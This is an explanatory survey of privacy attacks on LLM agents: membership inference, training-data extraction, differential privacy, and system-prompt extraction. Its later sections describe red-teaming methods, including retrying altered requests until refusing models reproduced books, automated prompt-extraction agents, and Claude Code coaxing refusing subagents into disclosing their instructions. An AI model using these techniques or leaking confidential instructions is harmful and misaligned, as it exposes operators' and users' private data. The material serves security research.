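# Privacy leakage from LLM agents: inferring training data, prompts and interaction history

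## What an agent holds and how it can leak

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools and memory, which carries out tasks over many steps. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, it can query a database, open web pages, send mail and keep notes for the next session. An agent can leak two kinds of private data. The first is the text developers used to train the model. The second is everything people have told the agent since then, which consists of the developer's instructions, users' requests and records of earlier conversations. Researchers first attacked training data, from about 2017, then prompts, from 2022, and most recently agent memory.

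A medical clinic might use an assistant that answers patients' questions, books appointments and drafts letters for the doctors. The assistant runs on a model whose weights are the numbers learned in training. Weights can store pieces of the training text in a form that an attacker can recover (memorization), and if the clinic trained the model further on its own files, those pieces may come from patient notes. Before each conversation, the software inserts a system prompt, which contains the clinic's standing instructions on tone, opening hours and what to refuse. The user prompt follows, such as a question about a test result. The assistant also has agent memory, which is stored records of past interactions that it retrieves in later tasks, and tools that reach the patient database, the calendar and the web.

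With a chatbot, a developer could screen for private data in one place, the final answer. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey whose examples include clinical agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) argue that an agent has no single place to check. To look up a test result, a clinical agent writes a database query that names the patient, receives the matching rows, passes some of them to another tool and may save a summary to memory. Any of these steps can expose the result even when the final answer contains nothing private. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar weak points, including messages between agents, since information shared with one agent can spread through a whole fleet without access checks.

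What an attacker can do depends on their position. Another patient has only black-box access, meaning they can send queries and read answers but cannot see the weights or the memory store. The operator of a website or tool sees whatever the assistant sends there, and can also plant instructions in the content it returns, which is called indirect prompt injection. A network observer, such as an internet provider, usually cannot read encrypted traffic but does see which sites the assistant contacts and when. This kind of indirect trace is called a side channel. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) found that web research agents visit 70 to 140 domains, in timing patterns distinctive enough to reveal the user's prompt and personal traits.

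The service provider that hosts the model or the memory can see the most. Security researchers often assume this provider is "honest but curious", meaning it runs the service as agreed but tries to learn from the data passing through. Someone who obtains the model's weights has white-box access. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) describes grey-box attackers, who have more than black-box but less than white-box access. For instance, they may know which public model the developer started from.

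| What the clinic's assistant holds | Who is well placed to attack it | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any user; anyone with a copy of the weights | Whose records were in the training data, or the text itself |
| System prompt | Another user, including a competitor posing as a patient | The clinic's instructions |
| Current request | Network observer, tool operator, service provider | What this patient asked |
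| Agent memory | Another user, service provider | What earlier patients asked |
| Tool access | Website or tool operator who plants instructions | Whatever the tools can reach |

### How one survey sorts the attacks

*Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a book-length survey, treats privacy leakage as a threat to the agent's "brain", its language model. The survey divides this threat into inference of training data and inference of interaction data, with two attacks under each.

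The survey groups membership inference and data extraction under training data. Membership inference decides whether a given text was in the training set, and data extraction gets the model to output training text. In the survey's example of membership inference, an attacker wants to know whether a healthcare chatbot was trained on a particular patient's record. The attacker computes a score g(x; θ) between 0 and 1 for the record x and the model θ, and declares x a member if the score exceeds a threshold η. Extraction is harder because the attacker starts without the record and has to recover it. The survey's paragraph on data extraction also covers an attack that recovers some of a commercial model's internal parameters, even though these are not training data.

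The survey's interaction data category includes system prompt stealing and user prompt stealing. It writes both as one inversion problem: given an output y, find the prompt p that maximises p(p | y; θ), the probability that this prompt produced that output. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so practical attacks use various shortcuts. *Navigating the Risks* (2024) distinguishes leaking, where an attacker's query induces the model to repeat its prompt, from stealing, where the attacker reconstructs the prompt from outputs alone. The survey's labels blur this distinction, which matters for defence because a filter that looks for suspicious queries will catch little when the queries are ordinary.

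For defence, Liu and colleagues name these families:

- differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to training or to outputs;
- federated learning, in which organisations improve a model together without exchanging raw data;
- homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation, which compute on encrypted inputs;
- trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor;
- ownership marks that a data holder embeds in private data to trace misuse;
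- machine unlearning, which tries to remove chosen records from a trained model.

These defenses protect against different attackers. Encryption and sealed hardware protect the clinic against the company that runs its servers, but not against another patient who asks the right question, because the system decrypts its answer for whoever is asking. Federated learning keeps raw files on site, but the finished model can still memorize them. Marks help after a leak, and unlearning requires someone to specify which record to remove. Of these defenses, only differential privacy quantifies how much a model's outputs can reveal about one record. The survey's mitigation section has no separate category for prompts, though elsewhere the survey mentions one technique for protecting system prompts.

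The survey covers attacks on memory in a different chapter, on "extrinsic" safety, alongside threats from the environment and from other agents. Nearly all the work there concerns poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the agent's memory so that the agent will retrieve it and act on it. One such attack succeeded 90% of the time with five planted texts per target question. An entry on Microsoft's Copilot touches on confidentiality, but the survey has no separate category for the theft of stored records. FoundationAgents' *Awesome-Foundation-Agents*, the reading list that accompanies the survey, is organized the same way. A year later, Lahjouji and Colaco did count memory theft as a privacy risk. Crafted inputs can make an agent reveal stored records, including those of other users.

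### Membership inference as a game

Revealing that a record was in a data set can be damaging by itself. Salem and colleagues point out that if a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with an infectious disease, anyone who confirms that a neighbour's record was in the training set learns that the neighbour was infected.

Researchers define the attack as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who stands in for the model's owner. In the version that Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, use, it runs as follows:

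1. The challenger draws a set of records from some population and trains a model on them.
2. The challenger flips a coin. Heads, they pick a record from the training set; tails, they draw a fresh record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record, may query the model and may draw further records from the population, and then guesses how the coin fell.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time, so Salem and colleagues rescale the win rate as 2 × (win rate) − 1. They call the result the attacker's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The fresh records must come from the same population as the training records. If they differed visibly, for example by carrying later dates, the attacker could win without using the model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that when a training set is very large, many texts outside it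 closely resemble texts inside it, which blurs the distinction the attacker is asked to make.

Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker labels every record whose score passes a threshold a member of the training set. A simple score uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the record. Training lowers the loss on training records, so a low loss suggests that a record is a member. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members labeled the same way. A looser threshold raises both. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve. The area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

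The AUC is a poor guide to harm. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random on the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Their average accuracy is identical (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005), but A exposes one user in a thousand with certainty, while B is useless. The AUC also obscures this difference, since an attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses at random on the rest has an AUC of only 0.5005 (the paper prints "≈ 51%", apparently a slip).

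They also show the problem on a real model, an image classifier that they trained on 25,000 pictures, with another 25,000 held back as non-members. The loss attack was 60% accurate overall, but mostly because it could identify non-members. It was right about all of the 1% of pictures with the highest loss, which it classed as non-members. Among the 1% with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. With the false positive rate held to 0.1%, it found no members.

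Low false positive rates are especially important because members are usually rare. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 townspeople against the clinic's model, and 100 of them were in the training data. An attack with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 1% correctly flags 50 patients and wrongly flags 999 other people, so about one accusation in twenty is correct. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% reduces the wrong accusations to about 100, so about one in three is correct. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes the true positive rate at a low false positive rate as the usual metric.

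The choice of record also affects the result. Salem and colleagues observe that a randomly drawn record measures the risk to an average person, while a record chosen by the attacker measures the worst case, and that unusual records tend to be at greater risk. Auditors therefore use canaries, which are unique invented strings that they plant in the training data. For example, they might add a made-up patient with a random twelve-digit number. If the trained model outputs that number, or assigns it a far higher probability than other random numbers of the same length, the planted copy is the only plausible source. Canaries give a strong test, but Carlini and colleagues point out that they require altering the training run, whereas an ordinary membership attack works on a model that has already been trained.

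### Differential privacy and its limit on attackers

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one record can change what a computation outputs. Let M be a randomised computation, such as training a model with added noise, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

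A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. The term δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the e^ε limit fails. When both are 0, the two data sets give identical distributions of outputs, so the model reveals nothing about the record and has learned nothing from it.

The inequality translates directly into the membership game. Let D contain the patient's record and D′ lack it, and let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to say "member". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the attacker's true positive rate and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false positive rate, so

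true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39. An attacker who wrongly accuses 0.1% of non-members can therefore identify at most about 0.74% of members, if δ is negligible. The same calculation for other values of ε, again with 0.1% of non-members wrongly accused, gives these ceilings:

| ε | Largest share of members the attacker can identify |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% |
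| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the formula gives more than 100%, so the ceiling in the table comes instead from applying the definition to the records that the attacker does not accuse. At this ε, the definition guarantees almost no protection. The mathematics no longer rules out an attack that reaches the ceiling, though such an attack may not exist.

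*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) proves a related limit on the gap between the true and false positive rates. At ε = 2, the gap can be as large as 0.76, with the attacker correctly identifying 88% of members and mistaking 12% of non-members for members. The same ε therefore looks loose on average, even though it looks strict at a false positive rate of 0.1%. These limits hold even against an attacker who already knows every other record in the training set. The paper describes that attacker as often unrealistically strong, which is a reason to expect real attacks to do worse than the limits allow.

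Auditors can also use the inequality in reverse, to calculate a lower bound on ε from an attack's measured success. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) sets up the game with two data sets that differ in one record and measures how well an attacker tells the resulting models apart. An attack that reliably finds 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% would show that ε is at least ln 50, about 3.9, even if the developer had claimed a smaller value.

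The clinic's protection depends heavily on what counts as "one record". If a patient has three notes in the training data and the guarantee covers single notes at ε = 2, the guarantee for the patient weakens to ε = 6, and the ceiling rises from 0.74% to 40%. DP training doesn't protect the system prompt or the current request, because both are meant to change the output. DP suits stored records better, but an agent consults them repeatedly, and each answer adds to the total ε. Lahjouji and Colaco list accounting for this total over a session as an open problem. Under the simplest rule, the ε values are added together, so ten answers at ε = 0.5 give ε = 5, which raises the ceiling from 0.16% to about 15%.

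## Training data, 2017 to 2026

### The likelihood-ratio attack

In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues showed that membership inference worked against machine-learning classifiers. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace the idea to genetics, where researchers had inferred whether a published set of statistics included a particular genome. Models usually fit their training data better than new data, and Shokri's team used this difference to tell the two apart. To learn what the difference looks like, they trained "shadow models" that imitated the target. Because they knew which records each shadow model had seen, they could train a further model to recognise training records from a classifier's answers.

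A good fit is weak evidence by itself, because some texts are easy to predict for any model. A standard consent form will have a low loss whether or not the clinic trained on it, while a doctor's oddly worded note may have a high loss even after training. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects for this by measuring how much difference training makes to one particular record:

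1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's training data and trains many reference models on random halves of it, so that about half of the models see the record.
2. The attacker computes the record's loss under every reference model. This gives one group of losses from models trained with the record and another from models trained without it. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group.
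3. The attacker measures the record's loss under the target model.
4. The attacker divides the height of the "with" curve at that loss by the height of the "without" curve. A high ratio suggests a member.

Suppose the doctor's note has an average loss of 2.0 in models trained on it and 2.6 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups. If the target model's loss on the note is 2.1, the ratio is about 3.8, so this loss is nearly four times as likely if the note was in the training set. For the consent form, the two curves might coincide, making the ratio 1 whatever the target model's loss.

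The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other test on the same measurement finds more members at a given false positive rate, provided the two curves are right. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) points out that the attacker has to train many reference models and know a good deal about how the developer trained the target. Even one reference model is expensive to train when the target is a large language model.

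### Why early results on language models were misleading

Most researchers therefore used scores that take less compute and need only the target model. One divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size. Another, Min-K%, averages the probabilities of the least likely words. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that several such attacks had a reported AUC of about 0.8.

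Many membership inference results came from test sets that researchers had split by date. The WikiMIA benchmark counts Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Articles from the two periods cover different events and use different words, so a classifier can tell them apart without using the language model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Das and colleagues did this with a classifier that only counted words. It found 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best published attack on that benchmark. In 2024, when researchers drew members and non-members from the same source, most attacks did little better than guessing.

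Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test based on the order of a model's training data. They took a model partway through training and used texts it had already processed as members and texts still to come as non-members. The developers had shuffled the data beforehand, so the two groups should differ only in membership. Six attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly above chance.

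Larger models are somewhat more exposed to membership inference. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, with members and non-members matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for quality and date. The best attack had an average AUC of 0.68, much of it due to curated maths problems, and averaged 0.59 on pre-training data.

Some researchers still use flawed splits between members and non-members. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.765 to 0.871 for an older attack on WikiMIA, but these are weak evidence about privacy leakage. In *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026), the non-members include facts about later events and deliberately false answers, so an attack could succeed by recognising dates or errors.

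### What stronger attacks can do

The low-compute attacks might have failed because they were too weak, or because language models leak little about most of their training texts. To test this, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA at a scale nobody had tried before. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained the reference models on over 20 billion tokens (word pieces) of web text. Most experiments used 128 reference models per target, since doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

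LiRA clearly did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models were trained on each text once and had the usual amount of data for their size. The AUC was highest for the 85-million-parameter model, at 0.699, and only 0.553 for the largest model. Training on the data more than once made the attack more successful. With the total amount of training held constant, a 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over the full data set and 0.744 after two passes over half of it.

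*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports probably the best-controlled test so far and the strongest result of 2026 on clean data. The researchers reran the last 50 billion tokens of the initial training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Beforehand, they formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. The institute had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order, without the insertions. This gave the researchers a nearly ideal reference model, closer to the target model than any real attacker could expect to have.

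For documents inserted once into the training data, comparing the target model with a reference model gave an AUC of 0.767. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the attack identified only 3.8% of members (documents that were in the training data), or 8.8% after adjusting for noise in each document's score. If only 0.2% of the candidates were members, more than 99% of the documents flagged by the unadjusted attack would be false positives. Without a reference model, the usual scores performed close to chance because they mainly measure how predictable a text is.

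Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of text. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the unadjusted attack identified 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The experiment did not include clinical notes, but these are often short and formulaic too, so the clinic has reason to be careful.

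The attack also detected papers more often when they were repeated in the training data. At a 1% false positive rate, it found 6% of the papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each group had only about 100 pairs. Later training weakened the traces, and documents inserted early kept at most 21% of their initial effect. The subsequent training that turns the model into a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect in place, so it offers little defence.

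It is much easier to show that a developer used a whole collection than a single text. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. But the comparison texts must be of the same kind. When the test compared 13 scientific papers that the model was not trained on with Stack Exchange posts, it wrongly identified the papers as training data in over 99.9% of trials, because the model had been trained on similar papers.

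These results mostly concern text that appears once among billions of others in the training data. The clinic would instead fine-tune an existing model, training it further on a smaller data set, often in several passes. Fine-tuning also makes the attack easier, because the attacker can compare the fine-tuned model with the original public one. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes such an attack, which needs the probabilities that both models assign to each word but no further training.

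### Extraction, from GPT-2 to whole books

Extraction attacks recover training text from a model. In the usual test, researchers give the model 50 tokens from a training document and check whether it continues with the next 50. A model that fails on the first attempt may succeed on a later one. If it produces the passage with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

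A passage can leave a trace in a model's weights and still be practically impossible to extract. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of a passage with a 10⁻²¹ chance of being extracted in a single attempt, which would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract with 95% probability. Hayes and colleagues found a less extreme case. Of the 1,000 records that the membership inference attack LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were, but even the easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

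The first well-known attack on a large language model, in 2021, combined extraction with membership inference. A team led by Nicholas Carlini had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate a lot of text, ranked the results by membership score and checked the top candidates. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), such attacks recovered hundreds of verbatim training sequences, including rare and sensitive ones. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that a deployed chatbot was also vulnerable. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly, some of its answers contained training text. The longest verbatim passage was slightly over 4,000 characters.

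Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract much longer texts in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025, they tested four commercial models on thirteen books, eleven of them under copyright in the US. They used a fourteenth book as a control because it was published after the models' training ended.

The attack had two phases. First the researchers gave the model the beginning of a passage, usually the book's first sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent those two many randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. If the output was close enough to the original, they moved to the second phase and repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book. They stopped when the model refused,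 signalled the end or reached a limit on requests.

To score the output, they looked for matching stretches in the same order as in the book, joined those separated by small differences and discarded any result shorter than 100 words. Chance resemblance is very unlikely at that length. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave these results:

| Model | Altered requests before success | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of second phase |
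|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts to extract copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. Extraction of *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen books, failed in the first phase on every model, as did extraction of the control book.

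Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the models. Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models. The researchers mostly chose books that an earlier study found heavily memorized in another model, Llama 3.1 70B, so the sample is weak evidence about books in general. The figures may also understate what the models had stored. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text by restarting at each chapter and retrying after refusals. All four models date from 2025, and the results may not apply to their successors.

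### Personal data that appears once

Whether a model reproduces a famous novel is a poor guide to whether it will leak a patient's phone number, because the novel is copied and quoted across the web while the number may appear in only one document. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) compared how often they could recover common and rare email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company mail that is part of the training data of several open models. Their attack recovered 1,191 of the 4,422 addresses that appeared at least 50 times (27%), but only 3 of the 1,806 that appeared once (0.2%).

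A rate of 0.2% is a low risk for one person, but if it held for a training set with a million such addresses, about 1,700 would be recoverable. Three successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and other models and attacks could have very different rates.

There is also evidence that a model can memorize text that appears only once in its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined long copied passages that an open model, Comma, produced without a prompt. In 18% of cases, the passage's first 50 tokens occurred only once in the training data. The chance that any given rare passage gets copied could still be tiny, because the 18% is a share of copied passages only. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, depending on the model and the method.

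The book results show that refusals and output filters cannot be relied on to hold back what a model has memorized, but they don't show that commercial models will reproduce personal details they were trained on only once. For the clinic, the number of training passes over its files matters as well as the number of copies of each note, since a note that appears once but goes through training five times has had five exposures.

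### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy tackles the problem during training. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, which is the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the loss on it, and moves the weights by the average. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and so leave a distinctive mark. DP training changes each step as follows:

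1. Compute the gradient g of every example in the batch separately.
2. Clip it. If its length ‖g‖ exceeds a fixed limit C, multiply it by C/‖g‖, which shortens it to C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

Clipping limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise hides whether it contributed. Patterns that thousands of examples share add up and remain detectable despite the noise. The developer calculates a total ε from the noise level σ, the number of steps and the share of the data in each batch.

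Google used this method for all of the initial training of *VaultGemma* (2025), an open model with 1 billion parameters. Batches averaged about 518,000 sequences, and σ was about 0.61. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2, with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. It detected no memorization, even counting near matches, whereas all the earlier Gemma models trained without DP showed some memorization.

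Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. On ARC-E, a set of school science questions, it scored 51.8, against 71.3 for the similar-sized Gemma 3 1B and 51.1 for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it scored 11.2, against 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier.

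In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that DP also makes models state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write articles on some of the same topics and checked each claim against the original. On AI topics, which were mostly new to the model, 37.7% of claims were correct without DP, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The untuned model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 had not measurably improved accuracy. The drop at ε = 16 was statistically significant on science topics but not on AI topics.

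Differential privacy (DP) spread the model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A fact also had to appear several times before the model learned it. This is partly intended, since DP should hide a fact that appears in only one record. But when the models hadn't learned a fact, they often generated a false one instead, which could be dangerous in a medical assistant. Accuracy suffered even at ε = 8, where DP guarantees almost no protection.

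VaultGemma's smaller ε protects single sequences, not people, so it weakens in the same way as a guarantee for single patient notes. With ten sequences about the same patient, ε rises to 20 and the allowance δ rises from about one in ten billion to almost 1%. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, the limit on the true positive rate exceeds 100% unless the attacker mistakes fewer than about one in 485 million non-members for members, so the bound is useless in practice.

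Repeating a single document can weaken the guarantee until it offers little protection. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. Each copy counts as a separate sequence, so seven copies give ε = 14. The model may still be hard to attack, as the memorization test suggests, but the evidence for that is experimental rather than mathematical. A clinic that wants a guarantee for each patient would have to group all of a patient's records before training and clip their combined contribution, which usually requires more noise or more patients to keep the same model quality.

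Differentially private (DP) fine-tuning protects only the data used in the fine-tuning. If a clinic starts from an ordinary public model, whatever that model memorized in earlier training remains in the fine-tuned model.

### Deduplication, federated learning and unlearning

Deduplication removes repeated texts before training. It takes little compute, and the evidence for it is good. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies in which models regenerated duplicated sequences much more often than others. Deduplication does not protect a record that appears only once. It can also miss a phone number that appears in ten differently worded letters, and it helps little if the developer then trains on the remaining copy many times.

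In federated learning, each clinic trains on its own records and sends only weight updates to a central server, which combines them. This avoids the risk of keeping all the patient notes in one large store, but the shared model can still memorize them, and the updates can also leak information to anyone who sees them. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) cites a membership attack on federated language models that Deng and colleagues published the same year. Clinics can add DP to federated training, with the same loss of quality.

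A clinic can use unlearning when a patient asks it to remove their data from a model that has already been trained. Retraining without the patient's records is the reliable method, but it is very expensive for a large model. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights to reduce the records' influence. With either approach, the clinic may overlook the same information elsewhere in the training data. Deleting a conversation from the agent's memory does not change the weights.

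It is also hard to check whether approximate unlearning has worked. Wang and colleagues mention membership inference as a possible test, but most attacks perform close to chance on records known to have been in the training data. If an attack fails after unlearning, the record may be gone, or the attack may never have been able to detect it. A convincing check would need an attack that detected the same record before unlearning, ideally with a reference model trained without that record. However, a developer who already had that model would have little need for unlearning.

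## System prompts and user prompts, 2022 to 2026

### Why a model can repeat its instructions

A system prompt is easier to extract than training data because the software supplies its full text with every request, so the model doesn't have to recall it from its weights. When a clinic uses a model to answer patients, the clinic's instructions and the patient's message reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model computes the probability of each next token from everything before it. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the system prompt priority, but nothing in the computation stops the model from copying the instructions into its answer. Models also need the ability to copy earlier text, for instance to quote a patient's question in a letter.

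The first published attacks were simple. According to *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024), Perez and Ribeiro extracted prompts in 2022 with a one-line request to print the text above. But an attacker who gets an answer this way can't tell whether it is the real prompt or text the model made up.

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), Yiming Zhang and colleagues describe a way to check whether an extracted prompt is genuine without seeing the original. They wrote five requests, had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more and sent all 105 to the target model, for less than $1 per prompt on GPT-4. A separate language model then compared the answers and estimated how likely each was to be genuine. This works because invented prompts tend to vary more between answers than copied ones do. They also found that blocking any answer that contained the prompt was not enough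 to prevent extraction, since a model can translate or reword its instructions.

Later attackers automated the writing of requests. *LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train an open model to write them, rewarding it when the target's answer closely matched a known prompt. On GPT-4o, the model's requests had an average word-matching score of 0.745 on new prompts, compared with 0.471 for handwritten requests.

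### How well the defences hold

Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, gave five models system prompts from three public collections, so they knew the correct text. To score an attack, they converted the original and the extracted prompt into vectors that represent their meaning and counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 as a success (1 means that the vectors point in the same direction). Without a defence, the best attack on GPT-4 succeeded for 99% of the prompts in one collection of short prompts and 87% of the long ones. They then tested three defences, which left these success rates:

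| Defence | GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 | Three smaller open models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction not to reveal the prompt | 0% | 0–79% |
| Instructions both before and after the prompt | 0–1% | 0–68% |
| Output filter | 0–2% | 0–32% |

The filter replaces an answer with a refusal if the answer contains the whole prompt or a long enough run of words from it. It doesn't rely on the model following instructions, which probably explains why it did better on the smaller models. However, it only catches copies, so a paraphrase that reveals every rule could pass the filter and also score below 0.9. The figures for the plain instruction may also be unreliable, because in every test they are identical for all three attacks, which would be surprising for separate measurements.

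Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, used a coding agent as the attacker. The agent chooses among 28 handwritten techniques, half of which take a single message and half a longer conversation, and learns which ones work on each target. Before every attempt, it gives each technique s the score

r̄ₛ + √2 · √(ln N / nₛ),

where r̄ₛ is the technique's success rate so far, nₛ is the number of times the agent has tried it and N is the total number of attempts. Suppose the agent has made ten attempts. A technique that worked in two of four tries scores 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57, while one that failed on its only try scores 0 + 2.15, so the agent gives the second technique another chance.

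In January 2026, the researchers ran the agent against 41 commercial and open models and reported success on all of them. A single direct question about their instructions was enough for 33 models. GPT models were the most resistant, one of them for 11 turns. But the researchers didn't know most of the true prompts, so they counted an extraction as successful when the results of repeated attempts had an average similarity to each other of at least 0.7.

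Agreement is weaker evidence than a match with the original. In 68% of cases, the agent obtained only a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless, which a model could produce consistently from its training without a hidden prompt. Only Grok gave the actual text of its prompt. Eleven models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one however the agent prompted them, so consistent answers can be wrong. The 100% success rate therefore overstates how many prompts the agent recovered.

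The evidence is better where the researchers could obtain the true prompt. The prompt they extracted from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the text its developer, xAI, had published. For one part of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the similarity was 0.94 to a prompt that outsiders had recovered by unpacking the program. The similarities were 0.87 for Gemini CLI and 0.67 for Codex CLI, two other coding agents whose source code contains their prompts. In an example of one agent attacking another, Claude Code disclosed its own instructions when asked, then persuaded its subagents, which had at first refused, to disclose theirs.

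To test defences, Zheng and colleagues gave four models prompts whose text the researchers already knew. The extracted text's average similarity to the original was 0.719 without a defence and 0.676 with a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt, a reduction of 6.0%. A longer defence that described the attack techniques and how to respond to them lowered it to 0.587, a reduction of 18.4%. On Claude Opus 4.5, the plain instruction made the extracted text slightly more similar to the original.

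These results do not necessarily contradict the 0% that Das and colleagues found for a plain instruction on GPT-4, because the two teams measured different things. Das's team required a similarity of 0.9 for success, and the average of 0.719 is well below that. An instruction can therefore prevent nearly all close copies but do little against paraphrases. The agent in *Just Ask* could also change its approach after a refusal, whereas Das's team used fixed requests.

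Similarity scores can rate a false version of a prompt above a correct one. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A false version that tells the agent to refuse these tasks scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a correct version with different wording and formatting scored 27.

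Li's team instead counted how many of a prompt's key terms, such as tool names and rules, an attack recovered. They tested 150 prompts on GPT-4o, some of them over 4,000 tokens long. An older attack worked less well on longer prompts and when the software showed only the final answer. The team's own attack works out the prompt's general structure, then uses each part it recovers to ask about the next. It found 31% of the key terms on average, compared with 20% for the best earlier method. The long prompts of real agents are therefore harder to steal than the short ones used in most tests, at least on this model from 2024.

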